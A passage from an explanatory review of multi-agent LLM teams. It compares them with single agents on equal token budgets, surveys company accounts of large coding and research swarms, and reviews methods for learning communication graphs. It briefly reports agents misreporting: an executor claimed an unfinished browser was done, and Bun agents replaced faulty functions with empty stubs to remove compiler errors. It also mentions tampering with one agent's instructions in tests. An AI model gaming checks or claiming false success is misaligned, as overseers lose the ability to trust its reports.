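An ordinary single agent usually stops long before it reaches a team's token limit. To see what a single agent could do with more tokens, Yang and Shi gave one the same limit as the team and had it plan each action, check the plan against company policy and revise it before acting. They tested this agent on the three combinations where the ordinary single agent scored below or close to 45%. They also ran the team with no token limit.

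| Success rate | Ordinary single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team | Team with no limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.0% |

With the same limit, the planning agent beat the team on both telecom combinations and tied with it on the airline one. Its one advantage over the team's orchestrator was that it could see the tool descriptions. The planning agent did not clearly beat the ordinary single agent on any combination, despite using about five times as many tokens, so extra planning was also a poor use of the budget. Without a limit, the Gemini team caught up with the ordinary single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

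Yang and Shi report that Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on reasoning problems, which involve no customer and often no tools. The single agents and the teams had the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Tran and Kiela also argue that an agent that makes perfect use of its context can do at least as well as any team with the same budget, because splitting the work can't add information about the problem. But the clinical test by Klang and colleagues showed that real models don't use long contexts perfectly, so teams may still have an advantage on long jobs.

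A single model can also use extra tokens by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Yang and Shi cite work from 2024 in which this often beat debate among agents with the same token budget. They also cite Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), who tested teams designed by software. Most did worse than taking the most common of five answers, although some cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions.

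Self-consistency needs answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a choice from a list. Voting on five financial reports or five versions of a program is much harder, so for those tasks the fairest comparison is probably between a team and one agent with the team's full allowance of steps. Kim and colleagues did not run that comparison on finance, where their teams gained the most.

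## What do organisations that run agent teams report?

Teams in the equal-budget comparisons usually had about three agents, and their jobs were short. Companies that sell AI agents have published accounts of running much larger teams, some with hundreds of agents working for days. These accounts can show that a structure worked once at a given scale, and often how earlier versions failed, but rarely that the structure caused the success, because the company seldom repeats the job with a different structure. Companies also choose which projects to write about, and most of them earn more when customers run more agents.

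Agents in ordinary use usually do less on their own. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026) cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Searching with one orchestrator

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a star topology, in which a lead agent plans the research, starts workers that search in parallel, and combines their findings. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports that there are usually three to five workers and that a separate pass adds citations. Each worker has its own context window and returns only its main findings, so the lead agent holds the team's record of the task.

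A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of a group of information-technology companies, a job that can easily be split by company. Research time on complex questions fell by up to 90%. Anthropic thought this structure suited most coding poorly at the time, because coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

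The team also used more tokens. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic's agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. The AI Engineer adds that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain is therefore little guide to how a single agent would have performed with the same number of tokens.

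Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, trained a model to run a star of this kind. In *Kimi K2.5* (January 2026), the orchestrator creates up to 100 workers for a job, and the team makes up to 1,500 tool calls. If a run reached both limits, each worker would average about 15 calls, so the subtasks are probably short. In one of Moonshot's examples, 100 workers each look for the leading YouTube creators in a different niche. The workers can't yet write to one another, but Moonshot's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* lists direct messages as a planned feature.

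Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train only the orchestrator and left the workers' model unchanged, which avoids having to decide which of them deserves the credit for a result. The reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating workers, because orchestrators in training often reverted to doing everything themselves, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. With that term alone, the orchestrator could learn to create workers with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that workers finish. The last term measures the quality of the result. Both λs shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the last term.

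Moonshot measures the length of a run in critical steps:

Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)).

The critical-step count adds the orchestrator's steps at each stage to those of the slowest worker, as in the formula for a star's completion time, but in steps instead of seconds. On broad searches, the swarm needed between 22% and 33% of a single agent's critical steps to reach the same target. Moonshot reports that this made the swarm up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

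Moonshot AI's published scores suggest that much of the improvement in accuracy has a simpler source.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | Not given | 79.0 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 17.8 points more than a single agent, but letting the single agent discard old material when its context window filled up gave 14.3 of those points. The swarm also had a generous budget of up to 100 steps per worker. Moonshot has since reported up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) accepts those figures as evidence of what the product can run, but not as a reproducible training result.

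### From equal agents to a tree of planners

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents. In January 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor researcher Wilson Lin, described a project to build a web browser from scratch with as little human help as possible. Lin later wrote a second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*. Together, the two posts describe five team structures.

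| Structure | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| One agent with a written plan | It lost track and announced success far too early |
| Equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and none took on hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor in charge of workers, and a judge | Everyone waited for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change midway |
| One executor that also planned, with no judge | It had too many jobs at once |
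| A tree of planners with workers | Cursor kept this one |

Cursor first used a lock on the file its agents shared. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or edited the file without it. Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check, which was more reliable, but the agents still preferred small, safe changes and worked for long periods without progress. Better concurrency control could not fix this, because the problem was the agents' choice of task.

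The executor in the fourth structure had to plan, research, launch workers, check on them, review, edit and merge code, and decide when the job was done. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did their work itself or claimed that the browser was finished. Lin concluded that it was overwhelmed.

In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole job but writes no code. It can give part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker does a single task in its own copy of the repository and doesn't message other workers. When a worker finishes, it pushes its changes to the shared repository, and the planner that requested the task receives a report with any concerns or unexpected findings. Instructions and reports therefore follow a tree, but the code doesn't pass through the planners.

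Cursor initially put an integrator between the workers and the repository to check quality and resolve conflicts. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, work piled up, so Cursor removed the integrator. It also stopped requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors, because a single typing mistake could stop the whole team while many agents left their own tasks to fix it. Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommends a separate clean-up pass before release.

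The browser run lasted about a week and produced more than a million lines of code. The agents made 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents, but in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Lin reported about 2,000 agents at once and thousands of commits an hour. The computer was sometimes the limit, because hundreds of agents compiling the same program at once overloaded its disk.

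In a widely shared post announcing the browser, which Fortune (2026) reported on, Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works". Lin later wrote that it fell far short of polished software. Some of its faults came from the instructions. Agents told to implement web standards spent time on obscure features, and they neglected speed until Cursor set time limits.

### Sixteen agents without an orchestrator

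In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini reports a project at Anthropic that used almost no structure. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. No agent assigned work, and the agents could not message one another.

Each agent had its own copy of a shared Git repository. To claim a task, it added a text file with the task's name to a folder in the repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed the result and deleted its claim. Software then started a new session with an empty context, so any information the agent needed from earlier sessions had to be in the repository's code, notes or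 progress files.

The agents took most of their direction from tests. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to work on. Running the full set took hours, so an agent normally ran a random sample of 1% or 10%. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, which let it notice when it broke something. The samples differed between agents and together covered the full set.

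This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, the operating system. The kernel (its core) either started or it didn't, so every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler, in three steps:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel fails, at least one of the selected files is at fault, so compile some of those with GCC as well and try again.
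3. Continue until the faulty files are known, and let each agent work on different ones.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search. The fix split one large task into many small ones without changing the communication structure.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile Linux for three kinds of processor, although on one of them GCC still had to handle an early part of the start-up code. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and, as quoted by Willison, found that it resembled "a competent textbook implementation".

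No one was in charge of the whole project, and this led to problems in the code. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise the design. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block commits that did this. Cursor had found strict checks unworkable with hundreds of agents, perhaps because a shared error holds up far more work in a team of that size.

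### A script in place of an orchestrator

A later project at Anthropic used an ordinary program to direct the agents. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and about fifty scripts that Claude had written.

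Each script ran a loop over a list of jobs, such as files to translate or errors to fix. One agent did the job, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 16 loops ran at once, with 64 agents sharing four working copies of the repository. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found a function that passed a block of memory to another library to close later, but then freed it immediately. The code had compiled without errors. Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers missed or how often they raised false alarms.

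The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared a working copy, and one of them ran a Git command that set aside all the agents' unfinished changes. Another agent restored the changes, and a third discarded them. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands. The agents also weren't allowed to run the compiler. The script ran it once at the start of a pass and divided the resulting errors, about 16,000 at one stage, among the agents.

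Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed that these workarounds often came with long comments, and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it.

After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The agents had written 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, or 113 for every one they wrote. Most of the tokens they read were billed at the lower price that providers charge for text a model has recently processed, and the total cost was around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work.

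Sumner spent three hours preparing a translation guide with Claude and then monitored the scripts for most of the 11 days, so the run was not unattended. The tests missed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, which users or developers found later. One came from a line that both checked a value and updated a list. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the released version of a program, so the update disappeared too, although the development version worked correctly. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, which is independent evidence that the rewrite is in use.

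Anthropic now sells these scripts as a feature called dynamic workflows. Its *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* (May 2026) says they can run "tens to hundreds" of agents in a session. Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* reports that, at launch, up to 16 agents could run at once and up to 1,000 in total. The script keeps the plan and all the intermediate results. The main agent receives only the final answer, so its context window doesn't fill up as an orchestrator's would.

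According to Anthropic's documentation, if an agent produces no output for too long, the software restarts it with the same instructions, up to five times. The restarted agent has no record of the earlier attempt, but any files changed in that attempt stay changed, so the agent may find half-finished work that it can't explain. If the fifth restart also stalls, a script running agents in parallel continues with an empty result in that agent's place. A script that doesn't check for empty results could then produce a report with a part missing.

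### Cursor's second swarm

On 20 July 2026 (*Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, 2026), Cursor published a comparison of its browser-era swarm with a new one. The task was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the agents had no internet access, no source code and no knowledge of the test suite used to grade them. However, SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training.

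The new swarm still has planners and workers. Most of the changes concern the shared code and the decisions behind it.

| Problem in earlier runs | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Two planners designed the same thing in different ways | Planners make design decisions themselves and may not give two branches the same question |
| Planners kept reversing each other's edits | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code refers to them |
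| Workers overwrote rival changes or abandoned their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Some files grew huge and attracted constant conflicts | Workers flag such a file, and another agent splits it up while new commits to it wait |
| Agents avoided changing central code | An agent may break it on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why |

The second row addresses the unrecorded decisions in Yan's Flappy Bird example. Cursor's code contains compiler-checked references to each design document. When an agent merges two contradictory documents, these references propagate the result to the code that depends on those documents.

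After four hours, the new swarm had passed 73–85% of the tests, depending on the models used, and the old one had passed 11–77%. All four versions of the new swarm later reached 100%. Lin gives the most detail about the runs with Grok 4.5.

| Grok 4.5 | Old swarm, about two hours | New swarm, four hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
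| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |
| Tests passed | Stopped early | 80% |

The old swarm made 68,000 commits in those two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's rate, so the new one must have made fewer than 1,000. Most of the fall in conflicts therefore came from agents making fewer commits. Lin also reports that the new system peaks at around 1,000 commits a second, but that must be from a different run, because the new swarm made fewer than that in the whole two hours.

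Of these accounts, this one comes closest to an experiment, since both swarms had the same task, models and time limit. But Cursor changed many things at once, Lin doesn't mention repeated runs, and there is no graded result for a single agent. Cursor also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it had wanted to use, because runs with it spiralled out of control and there was no time to adjust the prompts. Including that model might have made the published results look less consistent.

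Costs differed far more than scores. The Decoder read the totals for all the combinations from Cursor's charts.

| Planners | Workers | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so their price had the most effect on the total cost. With GPT-5.5, the workers cost $9,373 and the planners roughly $1,200, while in the cheapest run the workers cost $411 and the planners roughly $900. Lin concludes that only a few decisions in a large job need an expensive model.

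Composer 2.5 is cheap, but The Decoder puts its benchmark results level with those of GPT-5.5, so the test doesn't show that a strong planner can make up for weak workers. Cursor also has an interest in the conclusion, because Composer is its own model. Using an expensive planner did not always save money. Fable 5 used fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers, and the whole run cost two-thirds more.

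Lin lists mathematical problems among the other jobs the swarm has done, but gives no results for them.

### When tests can replace a planner

| Project | Who divides the work | Where the shared record is | Agents at once | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's research system | Lead agent | Lead agent's context | Usually 3–5 workers | Up to 90% less on complex questions |
| Kimi K2.5 | Trained orchestrator | Orchestrator's context | Up to 100 workers | Up to 4.5 times as fast as one agent |
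| Browser | Tree of planners | Git repository | Several hundred or more | About a week |
| C compiler | Each agent for itself | Git repository | 16 | Two weeks |
| Bun | Scripts, with an engineer watching | Four copies of a Git repository | About 64 | 11 days |
| SQLite | Tree of planners | Cursor's own version control system | Not given | Four hours to reach 73–85% |

The two projects without a planning agent had a ready supply of small, separate jobs. The compiler project worked through failing tests, while Bun had 1,448 files to translate, then compiler errors and finally failing tests. Software could produce each list of jobs and check whether a job was done, so no agent had to understand the whole project to assign the next one. When the compiler team reached the Linux kernel, its list shrank to one item, and sixteen agents achieved no more than one until Carlini found a way to produce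 a new list.

A research question doesn't come with such a list, so somebody has to decide which companies to look up or which angles to cover. A lead agent can do that in one step because the searches hardly affect one another. The browser was harder to divide because its parts had to work together and nobody had settled the design. Agents of equal rank could each find something to do, but they avoided the work that would have settled the design.

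The Bun rewrite required the fewest decisions, because the old code determined the design and Sumner's guide specified how to express it in Rust. SQLite's manual describes what the program should do but leaves most of its internal structure open, which may be why two planners in the old swarm could both design the same component.

Differences in locking may also explain why equal agents failed at Cursor but succeeded at Anthropic. Cursor's twenty agents all needed the same file, so one forgotten lock could stop all of them. Carlini's agents claimed each task with a separate file, so a forgotten claim would have blocked only that task. The models also differed. Lin found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while Carlini used its successor, which could compile large programs that Opus 4.5 could not. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to build the browser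 with Carlini's method or the compiler with Cursor's planners, and neither company reports having tried.

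## Can a system choose or change its own structure?

Cursor's engineers settled on a tree of planners after four other structures failed. Software can search in a similar way, by trying a team with many communication graphs and keeping those that do well. Many of these search methods favour sparse graphs, because dense ones use more tokens and can spread mistakes.

### Why a moderate density may be best

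The density of a graph is the share of possible edges that it contains. Adding edges spreads both correct insights and errors to more agents. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They used six GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Their graphs had no cycles, so the densest had 15 edges, with every agent reading from all the earlier agents. They removed edges at random until only a chain of 5 edges was left.

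For each graph, the researchers collected 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and 500 that it had answered wrongly. On the first set, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's answer became wrong. On the second set, they gave one agent the right answer and checked whether the team's answer became right. They combined the results for all the agents in one measure:

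Effect = (1/N) × Σᵢ Fᵢ/√dᵢ

N is the number of agents, Fᵢ is 1 if changing agent i flips the team's result and 0 if it doesn't, and dᵢ is the number of agents linked to i.

Errors had the largest effect in the full graph and up to 19% less in the chain. Correct answers had the smallest effect in the chain and 10.5% more in the full graph. These differences look small because each flip is divided by √dᵢ. A flip counts for 0.45 in the full graph, where every agent has five neighbours, but for 0.71 or 1 in the chain, where agents have two neighbours or one. If all agents are equally likely to flip the result, errors flipped it about 2.2 times as often in the full graph as in the chain, and correct answers about twice as often.

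Density therefore seems to amplify errors and insights by similar factors, so its overall effect depends on which are more common. Accuracy was highest at a moderate density. In a later test with GPT-4o on six benchmarks, randomly connected teams averaged 85.3%, chains 84.5% and full graphs 82.2%. But a debate method, in which agents normally read all the others' answers, scored 87.5%, so accuracy doesn't depend on density alone.

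Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the finding that chains resist errors. When the researchers tampered with one agent's instructions in the GPT-4o teams, chains and trees lost up to 11.8%. The earlier measure averaged over every position in the chain, and a single attack may do much more damage at some positions than at others.

A system can also improve communication in a sparse graph without adding edges. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent the original messages from two hops away as well as those from its neighbours, and merges near-duplicates. With 20 agents, this used 1.25 million input tokens, compared with 1.34 million for ordinary message passing.

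### Pruning a full graph

AgentPrune, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns which edges a team can do without on a given kind of task. Each edge has a probability, and the software draws a graph by deciding at random, edge by edge, whether to include it. Shen and colleagues use the same sampling step in a system of their own, which they train with a policy gradient:

∇E[φ] ≈ (1/M) × Σₘ φₘ × ∇log P(Gₘ)

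M is the number of sampled graphs, φₘ is the score of the answer that graph Gₘ produced, and P(Gₘ) is the probability of drawing that graph. Suppose an edge has a probability of 0.5 and appears in five of ten sampled graphs. If the team is right in four of the five graphs with the edge and two of the five without it, the update raises the edge's probability.

In Shen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, AgentPrune averaged 88.1%, about six points more than a full graph. A single agent using self-consistency scored 83.9%. In the propagation tests, however, AgentPrune's graphs were no better than random graphs of moderate density at balancing the spread of errors against the spread of insights.

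EIB-Learner, a system from the same study, tries to improve the balance between spreading insights and containing errors. One small network simulates how information moves along a chain, another simulates how it moves through a full graph, and the system mixes their suggested edges in proportions that depend on the question. It needed 40 or 60 training questions and averaged 91.4%. On three of the benchmarks, removing the full-graph half lowered scores by 3.6 points and removing the chain half lowered them by 1.8, so spreading insights may have mattered more there than containing errors.

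### Generating a graph for each question

A pruned graph stays the same for every question of its kind. G-Designer, also from 2024, uses a graph neural network (one that takes a graph as input) to design a graph for each question in a single step, and its training favours sparse graphs. *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GTD, a method that builds the graph gradually using diffusion. This technique, also used in many image generators, starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

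GTD first needs some data. The researchers ran teams with standard graphs on 50 training questions, which took about 400,000 tokens for GSM8K. They used the results to train a scorer, which predicts a graph's accuracy and cost on a given question, and a generator, which learns to recover good graphs from noisy versions. For a new question, GTD works as follows:

1. It starts with a random number for every possible edge.
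2. The generator predicts the finished graph, and the software samples five candidates from that prediction.
3. The scorer picks the candidate with the best weighted difference between accuracy and cost.
4. The software moves the numbers towards that candidate and returns to step 2, for 50 steps in all.

The agents start running only after the graph is finished. With three or four GPT-4o mini agents, GTD averaged 85.7% on six benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for G-Designer, 82.8% for a debate and 81.1% for one agent. (The paper reports 81.75% for the single agent, but its six scores average 81.1%.) Most of the gain over a single agent came from the scorer. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.1% to 88.4%, one point above the single agent.

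On GSM8K, GTD took 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 11.7 for the debate and 1.8 for one agent. It also lost less accuracy than G-Designer when agents gave wrong answers. With one faulty agent, GTD's accuracy fell by 0.3 points and G-Designer's by 2.1. With two, the drops were 2.1 and 6.8 points. The single faulty agent was always a "non-critical" one, so the single-fault result is little evidence of how GTD would perform with a faulty hub.

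Diffusion seems unnecessary for teams this small. Three agents have six possible edges and therefore only 64 possible graphs, but GTD scores 250 candidates, five at each of 50 steps. A program could instead score all 64 and take the best. Four agents have 4,096 possible graphs, still few enough to score with a small network. Larger teams would need a more efficient search, but Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about four agents.

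### Choosing partners in every round

GTD fixes the graph before the task starts, so it can't react to what the agents find. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTS, which chooses a new graph after every round. ACTS controls three agents running the same model: one solves the problem alone, one builds on its teammates' suggestions and one questions assumptions. The agents start fully connected and have two or three rounds, then a decision-maker reads all their answers.

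In each round, a small network picks one of six actions for each agent. The agent can switch off, answer alone, write to everyone, write to selected teammates, or request messages from everyone or from selected teammates. An agent that switches off or answers alone takes no further part in the discussion, and the run ends early once fewer than half of the agents remain. To select teammates, the network scores each one based on its role and the history so far, and keeps those with above-average scores.

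Training rewards a correct answer and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, up to a limit. Because the reward arrives only at the end, ACTS has to work out which agents' choices deserve the credit. It estimates a value Qᵢ for agent i's action and combines the estimates:

Q_team = b + Σᵢ βᵢQᵢ, with every βᵢ ≥ 0

The weights βᵢ depend on which agents are writing to which. Because none of the weights is negative, the team's estimated value is highest when each agent takes the action with its own highest value. Training took 50 runs with 15 examples from each subject area and did not change the language model. At the roughly 6,000 tokens per question that ACTS later used, training would have used about 300,000 tokens.

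| Average accuracy, nine benchmarks | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, one answer | 57.8% | 56.8% |
| Best fixed structure | 65.0% | 61.3% |
| Agent Q-Mix, an earlier scheduler | 71.8% | 63.2% |
| ACTS with fixed partners | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| ACTS | 75.0% | 69.4% |

The best estimate, from the last two rows, is that choosing partners adds about three points. Fixed partners also used 36% more tokens with GPT-OSS-120B and 54% more with DeepSeek. With both models, ACTS scored within a point of a single agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and used more tokens.

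The paper reports these scores as averages of three runs, but every score on the two 30-question AIME mathematics sets corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 30, as a single run would produce. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the paper lists 740 test questions. The fixed structures' scores fit that number, but ACTS's 50.67% with DeepSeek does not. No number of correct answers out of 740 gives that score, though 38 out of 75 does. Agent Q-Mix's 44.00% has the same problem. If the two schedulers answered a different set of questions, their lead on that benchmark means little.

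### Rewriting the communication program

The methods above choose edges but don't change the wording of messages. *QueenBee* (Tian, Yao and Cui, 2026) searches over short Python programs that determine who writes to whom in each round, what instructions the sender gets and when to stop. A language model, the planner, receives a program, a description of how it failed, and a record of earlier changes and their effects. It proposes a new version and predicts what will improve. The software then runs both versions on the same tasks and records whether the results support the prediction.

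QueenBee was tested on Silo-Bench, which splits the input among the agents. The search used 18 kinds of task, and the final test used 12 others. The table shows the average score with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, counting partial credit.

| | 2 workers | 5 workers | 10 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting program | 66.7 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Best fixed protocol | 79.2 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| Best rival search method | 79.2 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
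| QueenBee | 80.6 | 83.3 | 83.7 |

One QueenBee search used 5.5 million tokens, about 89% of them for running test tasks. G-Designer used 13.5 million with the same number of task runs. QueenBee's final program used 63,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,500–99,200 for the fixed protocols, so it would save as many tokens as the search used after about 150 to 505 tasks, depending on the protocol.

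The starting program was a relay, in which each worker passes on what it has received. The winning program is a star, in which all the data goes to one worker, the hub. The hub labels each piece with its source and broadcasts a complete copy, and every worker then calculates the answer itself. Three searches run without some or all of the memory of earlier attempts also found programs that gather and then broadcast, but these scored 66.7 to 77.8, compared with 83.1 for the full system. In two of them the hub computed the answer itself, and the third gave no instructions about what to broadcast. Luck in the search may explain some of the gap, but what the hub passes on seems to matter a great deal even when the connections are the same.

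A search with GPT-OSS-120B as the planner kept the relay and gave workers a general instruction to include what they had received. In one run, a worker left out ten items from the first agent, and the last worker left out 66 more. None of the five workers received all 100 items, and each gave a different wrong answer.

Once every worker has a complete copy of the input, the team has undone the split that made the task hard. This works as long as the whole input fits in each worker's context window, but then a single agent could read it all too. Tian and colleagues don't list a single agent among their baselines, although single agents beat teams in the original Silo-Bench tests.

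### How many learned edges a team needs

In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined the graphs that such methods produce. They first deleted random edges from G-Designer's graphs. Most deletions lowered accuracy, but a few left it unchanged or raised it.

E2-Explainer tries to find the edges a team can do without. For each edge, it runs the team five times with the edge and five times without. The edge's score is 0.8 times the fall in accuracy when the edge is removed plus 0.2 times the rise in disagreement among the final answers, and any change in the opposite direction counts as zero. A small network then learns from 40 questions per benchmark to predict which edges to keep in a new graph, so only training requires the repeated runs.

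A graph with ten edges needs 100 team runs per question, or 4,000 for the 40 questions. Five runs are too few to judge one edge on one question. If a team has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly with or without an edge, the edge will still appear to improve accuracy 27% of the time. Training on 40 questions should average out some of this noise.

The table shows what happened to G-Designer's graphs with Qwen3-8B, averaged over six benchmarks.

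| Removed | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 89.6% | – |
| 25% of edges | 90.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% of edges | 90.1% | 5.3% |
| 25% of edges and 20% of agents | 90.7% | 25.1% |
| 25% of edges and 40% of agents | 88.7% | 42.6% |

Removing three-quarters of the edges did not reduce average accuracy. Five agents in a graph without cycles have at most ten edges, so removing three-quarters of them leaves at most two, and the team is then close to an independent group. Much of the structure G-Designer had learned was therefore redundant on these benchmarks.

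Removing edges also saved few tokens, because every agent still had to read the question and write an answer. Most of the savings came from removing agents. This was riskier for programming, where accuracy fell by 6.5 points when 40% of the agents were removed, perhaps because the agents had different jobs.

E2-Explainer tests one edge at a time, which can mislead when two edges carry the same information. Each looks useless while the other is there, but removing both could lower the team's accuracy. The accuracy of the pruned teams suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

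### One method in five sets of tests

Each of these papers reports that its own method does best. Five of the papers tested G-Designer, so its results are more useful for comparing them. The one-agent scores are for self-consistency, except in ACTS's test, where the agent answered once.

| Tested by | Model | G-Designer | One agent | Best fixed team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
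| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 84.4% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Li, He and colleagues (E2-Explainer) | Qwen3-8B | 89.6% | 88.8% | Not given |
| Li, Yu and colleagues (ACTS) | GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 57.8% | 65.0% |
| Tian and colleagues, 5 workers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.3% | Not given | 72.9% |
| Tian and colleagues, 5 workers | GPT-OSS-120B | 21.7% | Not given | 40.8% |

G-Designer's lead over self-consistency ranges from less than one point to 6.1 points, and it scored lower than a fixed team in two of the five comparisons. The largest lead is probably overstated, because Shen and colleagues' single GPT-4o agent solved 82.3% of GSM8K when it answered once, while Jiang and colleagues report 87.5% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. All six comparisons come from researchers with a rival method, who had less reason to get the best results from G-Designer.

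The tests are narrow, too. Apart from Silo-Bench, they consist mostly of short questions and small programs, and the main comparisons used three to six agents. A good structure can add little on questions that one model usually gets right. Some test sets are also very small. E2-Explainer's MMLU results come from 153 questions. With that many questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than most of the differences reported.

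Accuracy and token use are the usual measures. ACTS, E2-Explainer, QueenBee and EIB-Learner report resource use mainly in tokens. GTD and LAMaS include seconds per question in their results, and LAMaS trains directly for speed. Only GTD and EIB-Learner include tests with a faulty agent in their main results. Using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a faster team, and pruning can remove the spare route a team needs when a message is lost.

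### Transfer to a new task or model

A learned structure is more useful if it still works when the task changes. E2-Explainer trained on G-Designer's graphs also worked on graphs from three other methods, saving 20–26% of tokens with slightly higher average accuracy. It also worked on teams of six after training on teams of five. But the researchers trained a separate version for each benchmark, so these results don't show that it transfers to a new kind of task. Predicting the best structure for an unfamiliar task may be hard in general, since Kim and colleagues' regression did poorly on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it.

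QueenBee's programs did work on kinds of task that the search had not used, though all the tasks came from Silo-Bench. The programs also worked with a different model. The table shows the scores of five-worker teams.

| Workers | Starting program | Program from a GPT-OSS-120B search | Program from a DeepSeek search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9 | 61.2 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.1 | 75.0 | 83.1 |

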